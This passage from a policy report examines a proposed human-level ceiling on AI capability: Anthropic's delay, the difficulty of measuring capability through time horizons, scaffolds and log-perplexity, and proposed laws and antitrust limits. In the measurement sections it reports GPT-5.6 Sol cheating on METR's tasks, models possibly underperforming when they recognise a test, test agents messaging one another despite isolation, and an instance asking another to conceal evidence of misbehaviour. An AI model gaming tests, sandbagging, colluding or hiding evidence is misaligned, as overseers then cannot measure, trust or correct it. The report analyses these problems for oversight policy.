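MSCI, whose share indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day, so those funds had to buy. Anthropic's shares had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day as the index change approached, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). According to Tech Trenches, they were up only about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so more than half of the day's gain came later. Index buying does not always raise a share price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100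 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

Amodei's essay also contained good commercial news for Anthropic. He wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons and that Claude was speeding up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as investors noticed the passage, according to Mynavi News (2026). Some investors who bought Anthropic may have been reacting to the prospect of Claude taking business from software companies.

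At most, the price shows that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. They had known since October to expect a delay of more than a month, and most of the value of a company priced for rapid growth depends on earnings years away. A permanent ceiling would change their forecasts for all of those years.

### Why a ceiling would be harder to keep

These limits were easier to bear than a ceiling because they were temporary, the company itself judged when to end them, and most of them depended on work that engineers could finish. For example, Anthropic's security staff can secure a computing cluster, and its classifier team can catch more misuse. A company that knows what would end a delay can plan around it and tell investors and employees that normal work will resume, but no safeguard would end a permanent ceiling.

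Unlike a single delay, a ceiling also sets a developer further back the longer it lasts. Suppose a developer leads by three months. If it delays its next run by six weeks, it loses half of its lead and then advances at its old speed. If it instead stays at a ceiling while rivals continue, it loses the whole lead in the first three months, and is nine months behind after one year and 33 months behind after three.

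Each week of delay may also now mean more lost progress. After working inside Anthropic from August to October, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to three times). At twice the speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay did earlier. The estimate is uncertain because METR's evidence was difficult to interpret and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If it is roughly right, a ceiling adopted now would put a developer further behind in its first year than one adopted in 2024 would have.

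Chinese competitors may gain less than this simple arithmetic implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and published ideas. If American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less new material to learn from, so the gap might not shrink. Similarly, a company that stopped at a ceiling would give them nothing above it to copy. But if only Anthropic stopped, they could still learn from OpenAI and Google, so this effect would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a ceiling mainly if all the leading developers adopted it together.

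A temporary ceiling, with a developer holding instances at human level until it can make stronger ones reliably safe, would be closer to what companies have already done. It would also have the same main weakness, because the company would judge its own safety while it was losing customers. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out. OpenAI's release of Astra after inconclusive tests is a discouraging precedent.

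### Whether one company's restraint spreads

Amodei argues that a responsible company can change its whole industry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

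Some practices have spread. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic's in 2023, and in September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access for embedded evaluators. Both practices left the companies free to build stronger models. There is less evidence that limits on capability spread. Anthropic and OpenAI each weakened their frameworks when they worried about rivals, so companies may copy each other's relaxations as easily as their precautions. Amodei announced the pretraining delay too recently for anyone to know whether others will copy it.

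thezvi notes that Anthropic sets its example while also racing to build superintelligence, and expects other companies to copy both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different doubt. When Amodei first asked the industry to slow down, in September, Anthropic was winning the race commercially, so its competitors could reasonably suspect that a slowdown would preserve its position.

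Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company than for one that is behind. A developer that kept to the ceiling while its rivals did not would lose its lead within months. Its influence over them would then shrink each year, so it would need to persuade them soon after adopting the ceiling.

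## Measurement: can anyone tell whether an instance is at human level?

A developer that keeps to a ceiling needs to know whether its rivals do too. Someone therefore has to examine each company's models and decide within months whether a single instance exceeds human level. If that takes longer, the threat of retaliation will not keep developers in the agreement. No existing test can settle the question, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers instead compare models by how well they predict text.

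### Uneven ability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September 2026, reports that it scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and a careful office worker might well do better.

Astra is already better than the best human at some mathematics. It solved two Erdős problems that mathematicians had left open, each for less than $250. The evidence on hacking is less precise, because Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows only that the test was too easy to find its limit. Astra could be slightly better than the best human hacker or far better. Yet it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, in a run by the ARC Prize Foundation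 using the foundation's standard software.

A field-by-field ceiling at the level of the best expert would require OpenAI to remove some of Astra's mathematical ability, and probably some of its hacking ability. Blocking requests, as Anthropic did with Fable, keeps customers from using a skill but leaves it in the model. A rule that exempted the fields in which models had already passed the experts would restrict routine computer work, which worries governments least, while leaving their greatest worry, hacking, uncapped.

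A literal rule would also ban pocket calculators, which are better than any human at arithmetic, so its drafters would have to decide how broad a field is. If "mathematics" is one field, Astra's failures on most of the Erdős problems count as evidence that it is within the ceiling. If fields are as narrow as "finding counterexamples in number theory", an inspector needs thousands of separate tests.

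A single score for overall ability would avoid the list of fields, but it assumes that intelligence is one quantity. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that assumption. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people, and that these failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad ability. An inspector would therefore learn little about an untested skill from a model's score on a tested one.

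Human performance is also uneven. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025) gives the example of ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. In 2010 the best AI misclassified 28.2% of the images. One human annotator misclassified 5.1% and another 12%, partly because the second had less practice. A ceiling set at the second annotator's level would have applied to AI well before one set at the first's. By 2015 AI had passed the better annotator, but Karnofsky still would not say that it was fully human-level at vision.

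Tests also stop being useful as models improve. Researchers introduced the Winograd schemas, short questions about what a pronoun refers to, in 2010–2011. In 2016 the best entrants in a prize competition barely beat chance, but by 2019 systems had reached 90%, partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Researchers then built a harder version without those patterns. People scored 94% on it, and a model scored 96.1% in 2022. A permanent ceiling would need a test that still works after several generations of models, and Karnofsky doubted in 2025 that anyone could still make a test that lasts.

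### The software around the model

The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day, from runs with different scaffolds. In the first run, Astra scored well below ordinary people on the foundation's puzzles. In the second, the scaffold included features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working context, and Astra matched ordinary people, scoring 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's announcement. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies' models. An inspector enforcing a ceiling would care more about the higher one, because customers get whatever the model can do with the best software available.

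Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, distinguishes three stages. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training teaches it to use that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge to a job. Each stage can raise performance after the previous one has finished. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, it could already improve its answers by writing out intermediate steps, and OpenAI then built its reasoning models by developing this ability. An inspector who tested GPT-4's quick answers in 2023 would have underestimated what the same kind of model could do with more thinking time and further training.

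Developers don't control every scaffold their models run in. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, were connecting Astra to their own scaffold on the day OpenAI launched the model. If Astra was more capable in that scaffold than in OpenAI's, an instance could pass inspection at OpenAI and still exceed the ceiling when a customer used it.

A rule could require developers to leave a margin below the ceiling for later improvements. Suppose the ceiling allows tasks that take a skilled person up to 40 hours, and a developer expects better scaffolds and longer thinking to triple what its model can do over the next two years. It would have to stop training when the model could manage tasks of about 13 hours. The margin would make the ceiling cost the developer more, since it would at first be selling a model at a third of the permitted level. People would also argue about the size of the margin,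 because nobody can prove in advance that the right factor is three rather than two or six.

### What a failed test proves

If an instance finishes a month-long project, inspectors know that it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts and tools in the time allowed. Inspectors can therefore use tests to detect a breach of the ceiling much more easily than to confirm compliance.

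METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how uncertain capability measurements can be. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and records how often it finishes tasks of each length. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) reported that the estimate depended on how it treated those attempts.

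| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Under a rule that allowed tasks of a working day and forbade tasks of a working month (about 170 hours), the last estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol well over the limit, at nearly seven working weeks. The other two fall between the permitted and forbidden lengths. The interval around the middle one runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, so it rules out very little. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It has also said that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which is unsurprising because the longest of them takes a person about a day.

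METR's usual method is sensible for learning how well a model does honest work, but it may be the wrong choice for a ceiling. A model that can find and use a flaw in its testers' software has shown a skill, arguably one that a safety rule should limit. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two honest testers could get different results with the same model.

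Besides the problem of cheating, the estimates were imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the ceiling had been four hours, METR could not have said whether the model was under it.

Models that recognise a test may also not show their full ability.

METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still concluded from OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the strongest existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion was useful, but a ceiling at human level would lie close to what present models can do, so an inspector would often have to judge differences smaller than the test's error.

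Better tests would be slow to build. To find out whether an instance can do month-long projects, a tester needs projects that take skilled people a month and has to pay people to do them. Twenty projects, each done separately by three people, would take 60 person-months, and models would improve in the meantime. In its latest capability update, METR combined time horizons with other evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

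Outsiders also see only what a developer lets them see. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version without some of its safeguards, which is better access than most testers get. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

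### Where one instance ends

A measured time horizon describes the whole system being tested, which may include several instances. Suppose a rule limits each instance to tasks that take a skilled person one day, and a customer gives an agent a ten-day project with ten separate parts. The agent hands each part to a sub-agent and combines the results. A tester who measures the whole system will find that it completed a ten-day task, while one who measures each instance will find that each did about one day's work and none broke the rule. Measuring each instance fits the proposal, which is meant to allow this division of labour.

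It fits less well if the parts follow one another. The first copy works for a day and writes notes, the second reads them and continues, and so on for ten days. Every copy stays within its limit, but together they carry out what the limit was meant to prevent, a single line of work that lasts longer than anyone supervises closely. Many agents already summarise their work when their context fills up and carry on from the summary. A company could reasonably call that one instance or a series of them. If copies write to a shared memory all day, even the company's engineers might struggle to tell which copy knew what.

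Inspectors could look at how much information the copies exchange. Ten copies are more like ten separate workers if each passes on a one-page summary than if each reads everything the others read. But a limit on the amount would be hard to set, since one page with the essential idea of a proof can be more useful than a thousand other pages.

A tester outside the developer who sees one good answer can't tell whether a strong instance produced it or a weak one tried ten times. Price and delay offer clues, but the developer sets both. Only its logs would show how many copies ran.

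Even those logs may not correctly show which copies worked separately. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its July cybersecurity test from one another, but they exchanged messages anyway. METR reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Testing each copy alone would not have revealed either behaviour.

### Log-perplexity

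Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different approach in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He asked developers to compare models by log-perplexity, a model's average error when it predicts the next token of text it has never seen. He also gave OpenAI's own figures, though companies usually keep theirs secret.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how log-perplexity is calculated. A tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. If the model gave the three words after "I" probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, its errors would be 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and its log-perplexity would be 0.84. A model that gave every correct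 word a probability of 100% would score 0.

Pachocki's figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The last column converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI noticed | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
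| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 47% |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown; Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | about 50% |

Basing limits on the pretraining score avoids several of the difficulties above. Testers need no human volunteers, no scaffold and no policy on cheating. Models eventually reach the top scores on benchmarks, but Pachocki expects the pretraining score to remain informative, as it has since GPT-2. The score also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computation would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computation more efficiently.

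Pachocki does not propose to hold models at human level. He wants a first limit that developers promise not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, measured by some concrete milestone, and then further limits after that. He has set neither a number nor a date, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. His post also lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Companies use different evaluation texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
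- Predicting the next token is not a task that anyone cares about in itself.
- The score misses progress outside pretraining. Reasoning in steps greatly increases what a model can do and does not lower its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of the text is unpredictable, so the error can't reach zero, and as models approach the floor, small improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability.

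The second weakness is the most serious for a ceiling at human level. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI learned that a model scoring 0.76 could solve open problems when it tested the model on them. Anyone who had set a ceiling at 0.76, believing that score roughly matched a human mathematician, would have discovered the mistake only after the model was finished.

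O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a measure of text prediction cannot show what an agent will do with access to outside systems. He would instead test whether a model completes tasks, respects limits on its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment. Scaffolds and cheating would cause problems for those tests too, but the tests would at least address the behaviour that a safety rule is meant to control.

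### A 61-fold gain that the score largely missed

The third weakness has already mattered. thezvi reads OpenAI's plot as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

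METR's analysis of the same data supports him. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The line up to February 2026 falls by about 0.022 a year, or between 0.07 and 0.09 in total, depending on when in 2022 it starts. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already 0.08, so the fitted line leaves little room for further improvement between GPT-4 and the start of 2026, though a straight line is a crude summary of a few scattered points.

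METR's time horizons show a very different trend over the same years. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* table, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That is a 61-fold increase, or almost six doublings. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20%, the increase would still be 49-fold.

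If governments had reacted to GPT-4 by setting a limit on log-perplexity just below its score, developers could have openly complied and still gone from models that handled a few minutes of a programmer's work to models that handled more than three hours. The limit might have made GPT-4.5 illegal, though that model mattered less. A limit on perplexity therefore needs a second limit on the finished product, and Pachocki does want "other measurements" alongside it. The second limit would have to use tests like METR's and would share their uncertainty about cheating, scaffolds and long tasks.

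According to Cotra and Denain, the score has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window, where the limit could bind, in about five or six months, instead of around three years at the earlier rate.

Observers disagree about how long the faster rate will last. The LessWrong forum user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks the simplest explanation is a backlog. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, on computers it had already bought. OpenAI itself mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and gives a smaller role to AI's contribution to its own development. If the backlog explains the fall, the next 0.08 could take much longer than the last. According to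 thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

### Comparing one company with another

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total error of 200. If the first company's software splits the file into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their models score 0.80 and 1.00. A minimum allowed score of 0.90 would stop the first company but not the second, although their models predict the file equally well.

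Dividing the total error by the number of bytes solves this part of the problem, because it gives the same result for both models, about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit when Microsoft became the first company to follow OpenAI. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own evaluation text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had OpenAI's permission to use its text. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own series may also contain a break, because the company changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected the older scores.

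The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI's sample is code from inside the company, and Pachocki says it would be a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. Training data must still affect the score to some degree today. A company that specialises in software would do well on this sample, while one whose model is strong in biology might appear to be well below a limit. Raschka mentions that some progress in pretraining comes from deciding how much code to include in the training data. Developers could therefore change the score by changing the share of code, without making the model much better or worse at anything else. A shared test would need many kinds of text that nobody had trained on, held by a third party that every company trusted to keep it secret.

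Few companies have published comparable figures. Calvin, the critic of Anthropic quoted earlier, suspects that METR saw equivalent figures for Anthropic's models and that the company redacted them. thezvi thinks Anthropic may have a legal reason not to publish, because companies that have just sold shares face restrictions on what they can announce, which for Anthropic last until 14 December. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap. Measuring open-weight models would be easy, though, since anyone can download the model and run the test.

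### Linking the score to people

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an attempt by Barnett and Besiroglu to translate log-perplexity, a measure of a model's prediction error, into human terms. A judge reads text and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The better the model predicts human text, the more the judge has to read. With each token, the judge gains, on average, evidence equal to the gap between the model's error and the lowest possible error for that text. Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of about 4.6, so the judge reaches those odds after about 46 tokens if the gap is 0.1, and after about 460 if it is 0.01. To pass for human through a scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, a model would need a gap below 0.0005.

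This expresses the score in human terms, but it depends on the floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model at 0.70 has a gap of 0.10. If the floor is 0.69, the gap is 0.01, and the same model would take ten times as long to detect.

The standard is also much stricter than a ceiling needs. Liu calculated in January 2024 that a model able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, assuming progress came from scaling up GPT models. Less than three years later, Astra produced publishable proofs for under $250. A model can prove a theorem without writing exactly as a mathematician does, and it can exceed the mathematician while a patient judge still recognises its style.

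Testing people directly would not help much either. Researchers could ask programmers to guess the next token of OpenAI's code and then calculate the programmers' log-perplexity in the same way. But a good programmer might do worse than GPT-3.5, which has seen far more code, and still be much better at designing a working system.

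## Laws and agreements: who could set and enforce a common ceiling

Even with a better test, holding rivals to a ceiling would require someone to choose the level, get access to every developer's models and have the power to stop a developer that exceeded it. No government does this for AI capability today. The closest proposals, from Anthony Aguirre, OpenAI and Amodei, differ greatly in how much they leave to officials' judgement.

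### Aguirre's limits on computation

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments hold AI's general capability at "approximately human level" indirectly, by limiting computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). No output of an AI model could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP a second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP a second.

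When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, no developer had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model. The speed limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's then-common H100 chips. *Taking control* (2023) had proposed a much lower worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP, about the amount used to train ChatGPT, with a multinational institution to enforce it. The proposed cap rose a thousandfold in 17 months, presumably because a cap far below existing models is much harder to win support for. Whoever sets a human-level ceiling would face the same pressure to raise it to the level of existing models.

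Aguirre's accounting rules matter as much as his numbers. He counts every computation that could have changed the output, including the model's training, the preparation of its data and the work of any other AI that contributed. If a small model learns from a large model's answers, the large model's training therefore counts toward the small model's total. He excludes discarded trial models, and the count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material.

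Suppose a company spends 6 × 10^26 FLOP on one model, has that model prepare the data for its successor, and spends another 6 × 10^26 on the successor. The successor's total includes both training runs, so it is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and breaks the limit, although neither run does alone. The rules would therefore slow the use of AI to build better AI.

They would also restrict collectives, which a per-instance ceiling would not. If a model took 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 10^26 remains for any single piece of work. A group of connected copies running at the top permitted speed would use that up in under 12 days, and could continue only after a person had significantly changed the work. The speed limit would still allow a million copies at once, if each needs a trillion operations per token and writes 100 tokens a second. Aguirre likes this sort of arrangement, and Keep The Future Human's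 *Engineering the future*, a web version of one of his chapters, describes combined systems that are highly capable as a whole, although no part is close to AGI.

He would enforce the limit through the chips themselves. One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Large clusters would stop computing unless a remote "governor" regularly renewed their permission. The US government would first ask companies to halt any training run that might exceed the limit, and could lift the halt if other countries refused to take similar steps. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then negotiate an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

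Better algorithms would weaken the limit every year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. If language models improved as fast, in three years 10^27 FLOP would do what 1.6 × 10^28 does now, and the agency would have to cut the limit to about 6 × 10^25 to hold capability steady. He admits that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues techniques behind leading models, estimates how many of them researchers could have discovered under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

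Aguirre also concedes that a computation limit probably won't prevent human-level AI unless it is quite low, so he adds liability. A developer would pay for any harm done by a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous, whether or not the developer was careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, which partly deals with the problem that a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system is "weak" (roughly, below human expert level at its intended tasks), narrow or passive, or by proving it safe. The exemption for weak systems comes closer to a ceiling at expert level than his computation limits do, though it makes exceeding that level expensive instead of illegal. The exemption for passive systems would cover even a superhuman system, as long as it takes no action of its own.

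### OpenAI's evolving limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, issued their call on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's statement sets out two principles. First, limits should govern how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

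The statement leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, so it does not set a ceiling at human level. Its thresholds would work as a series of temporary ceilings, each lasting until developers could produce the required evidence. Log-perplexity is its preferred measure, but it specifies no numerical threshold, penalty or enforcer, and it says that applying the standards will need judgement. As in the two-developer game, the argument for common standards is that careful companies should not lose ground to careless ones.

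### Amodei's pacing proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The law firm Holland & Knight gives an example of a checkpoint this could involve. A model that could exploit software weaknesses by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer could continue.

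Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation in Part 2, published the same day as OpenAI's statement. Mynavi News gives the fullest summary:

- Developers would have to assess risks before starting to train a frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release.
- A government agency, or third parties it authorises, would test and audit models, and the agency could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
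- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The agency could block a model that reached a set level of capability without safeguards to match.

Under the last principle, a human-level ceiling could arise without anyone legislating for it. If no developer could show adequate safeguards for models above human level, the agency would hold every developer at that level until one could. This would fit the temporary ceiling that the IABIED post favors. Amodei opposes a permanent stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

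The waiting period slows capability growth but doesn't cap the eventual level. Anthropic's own trial uses 14 days, which the mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds almost too small to discuss. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level, 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, and the proposed legal waits would add between a year and a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

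| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Computation behind any output, and running speed | National regulators, then an international agency | Chips lose permission to run; courts can order a halt |
| OpenAI's statement | How far AI surpasses people, in stages | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's proposed law | Models without matching safeguards; early use in AI research | A government agency, authorised auditors and embedded evaluators | The agency blocks training, internal use or release |
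| Anthropic's trial | Use of a new model in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic | No stated penalty |

### What each check can establish

Records of computation are the most objective evidence available. A chip can report how many operations it performed, and Aguirre describes hardware that could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation behind a training run. Inspectors could check this without seeing the model, which should make companies and governments readier to accept it. But a record shows only how much work the chips did. GPT-5 could do far longer tasks than GPT-4 mainly because of better methods, which a log of operations doesn't capture. Records are therefore best for detecting large training runs, and someone else has to find out what those runs produced.

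Embedded evaluators could do that. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that, under Amodei's plan, they would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. A large training run takes months and involves many people, so an evaluator who could read the schedule would probably learn of it within days, which is easily fast enough to keep the threat of retaliation credible in the monthly game.

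Evaluators would be less useful for deciding whether the finished model was over the limit, because working inside the company doesn't give them a better test. Their position is also weaker than that of the bank supervisors Amodei offers as a precedent, because banking law gives supervisors access, while METR has had to negotiate for it. Participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discuss what they call METR's monopoly on trust. One nonprofit could hardly supply resident evaluators to every frontier developer.

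Audits test a company's own account against evidence, usually at a fixed date. They would improve on present safety reports, in which Amodei admits "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic proposed, in a framework published in June, rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that developers could not pick the most lenient.

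Internal models are the hardest to cover and the most important. Customers, journalists and rival companies can test a released model, but only insiders know about one that a developer keeps for its own research. A ceiling that applied at release would miss internal models. Amodei's rule that developers assess risk before training starts, combined with evaluators who can see the training clusters, would close most of the gap. Neither would help with a developer that refused to admit evaluators, so a voluntary scheme would best check the companies that cooperate most.

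### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a contract not to train any instance beyond a set capability level, they could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the justification. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on the quantity, quality or pace of production. A per-instance ceiling would clearly limit quality, though not quantity. Lawfare, a legal website, warns that a pause might violate antitrust law if it works like a detailed agreement about when competitors will release products.

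Good intentions are a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their pay. The Court held the boycott illegal in itself, although better pay might well have improved the defence of the poor. A company that joined an illegal agreement could face criminal charges and private lawsuits for three times the damage it caused.

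Existing antitrust exemptions protect some related cooperation, but generally not a private agreement to set a ceiling. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the more lenient test to joint research ventures and limits the damages they can owe if they notify the government. That would protect companies that pooled their safety research. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict what members may research by themselves, as a ceiling would. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals, so OpenAI and Anthropic can safely ask Congress for a ceiling, even though agreeing on one in private would be legally risky.

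Companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines on the subject without replacing them. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls this a serious mistake. The agencies have asked for views on new guidelines. These would help somewhat, but the International Center for Law & Economics points out that the old ones never gave anyone immunity. Companies could use them to see which arrangements the agencies were unlikely to challenge, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

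Holland & Knight suggest that it would be legally safer for competitors to invest jointly in safety research and each set their own development schedule. Each company could also lawfully adopt a ceiling on its own. But the game theory favours conditional promises, and the more explicitly companies make their promises depend on one another, the more they resemble an agreement. In June, Anthropic made a slowdown pledge that would apply only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep it.

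Congress could solve the problem by setting the limit itself, so that companies would not need to negotiate with their rivals, or by exempting safety agreements approved by a government body from antitrust law. Amodei asks for government support of the second kind, with officials mediating the talks or waiving antitrust rules. Officials who mediate can also refuse terms that would only raise prices. But an American exemption would not bind the European Union, which has its own law against cartels.

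### What present rules require

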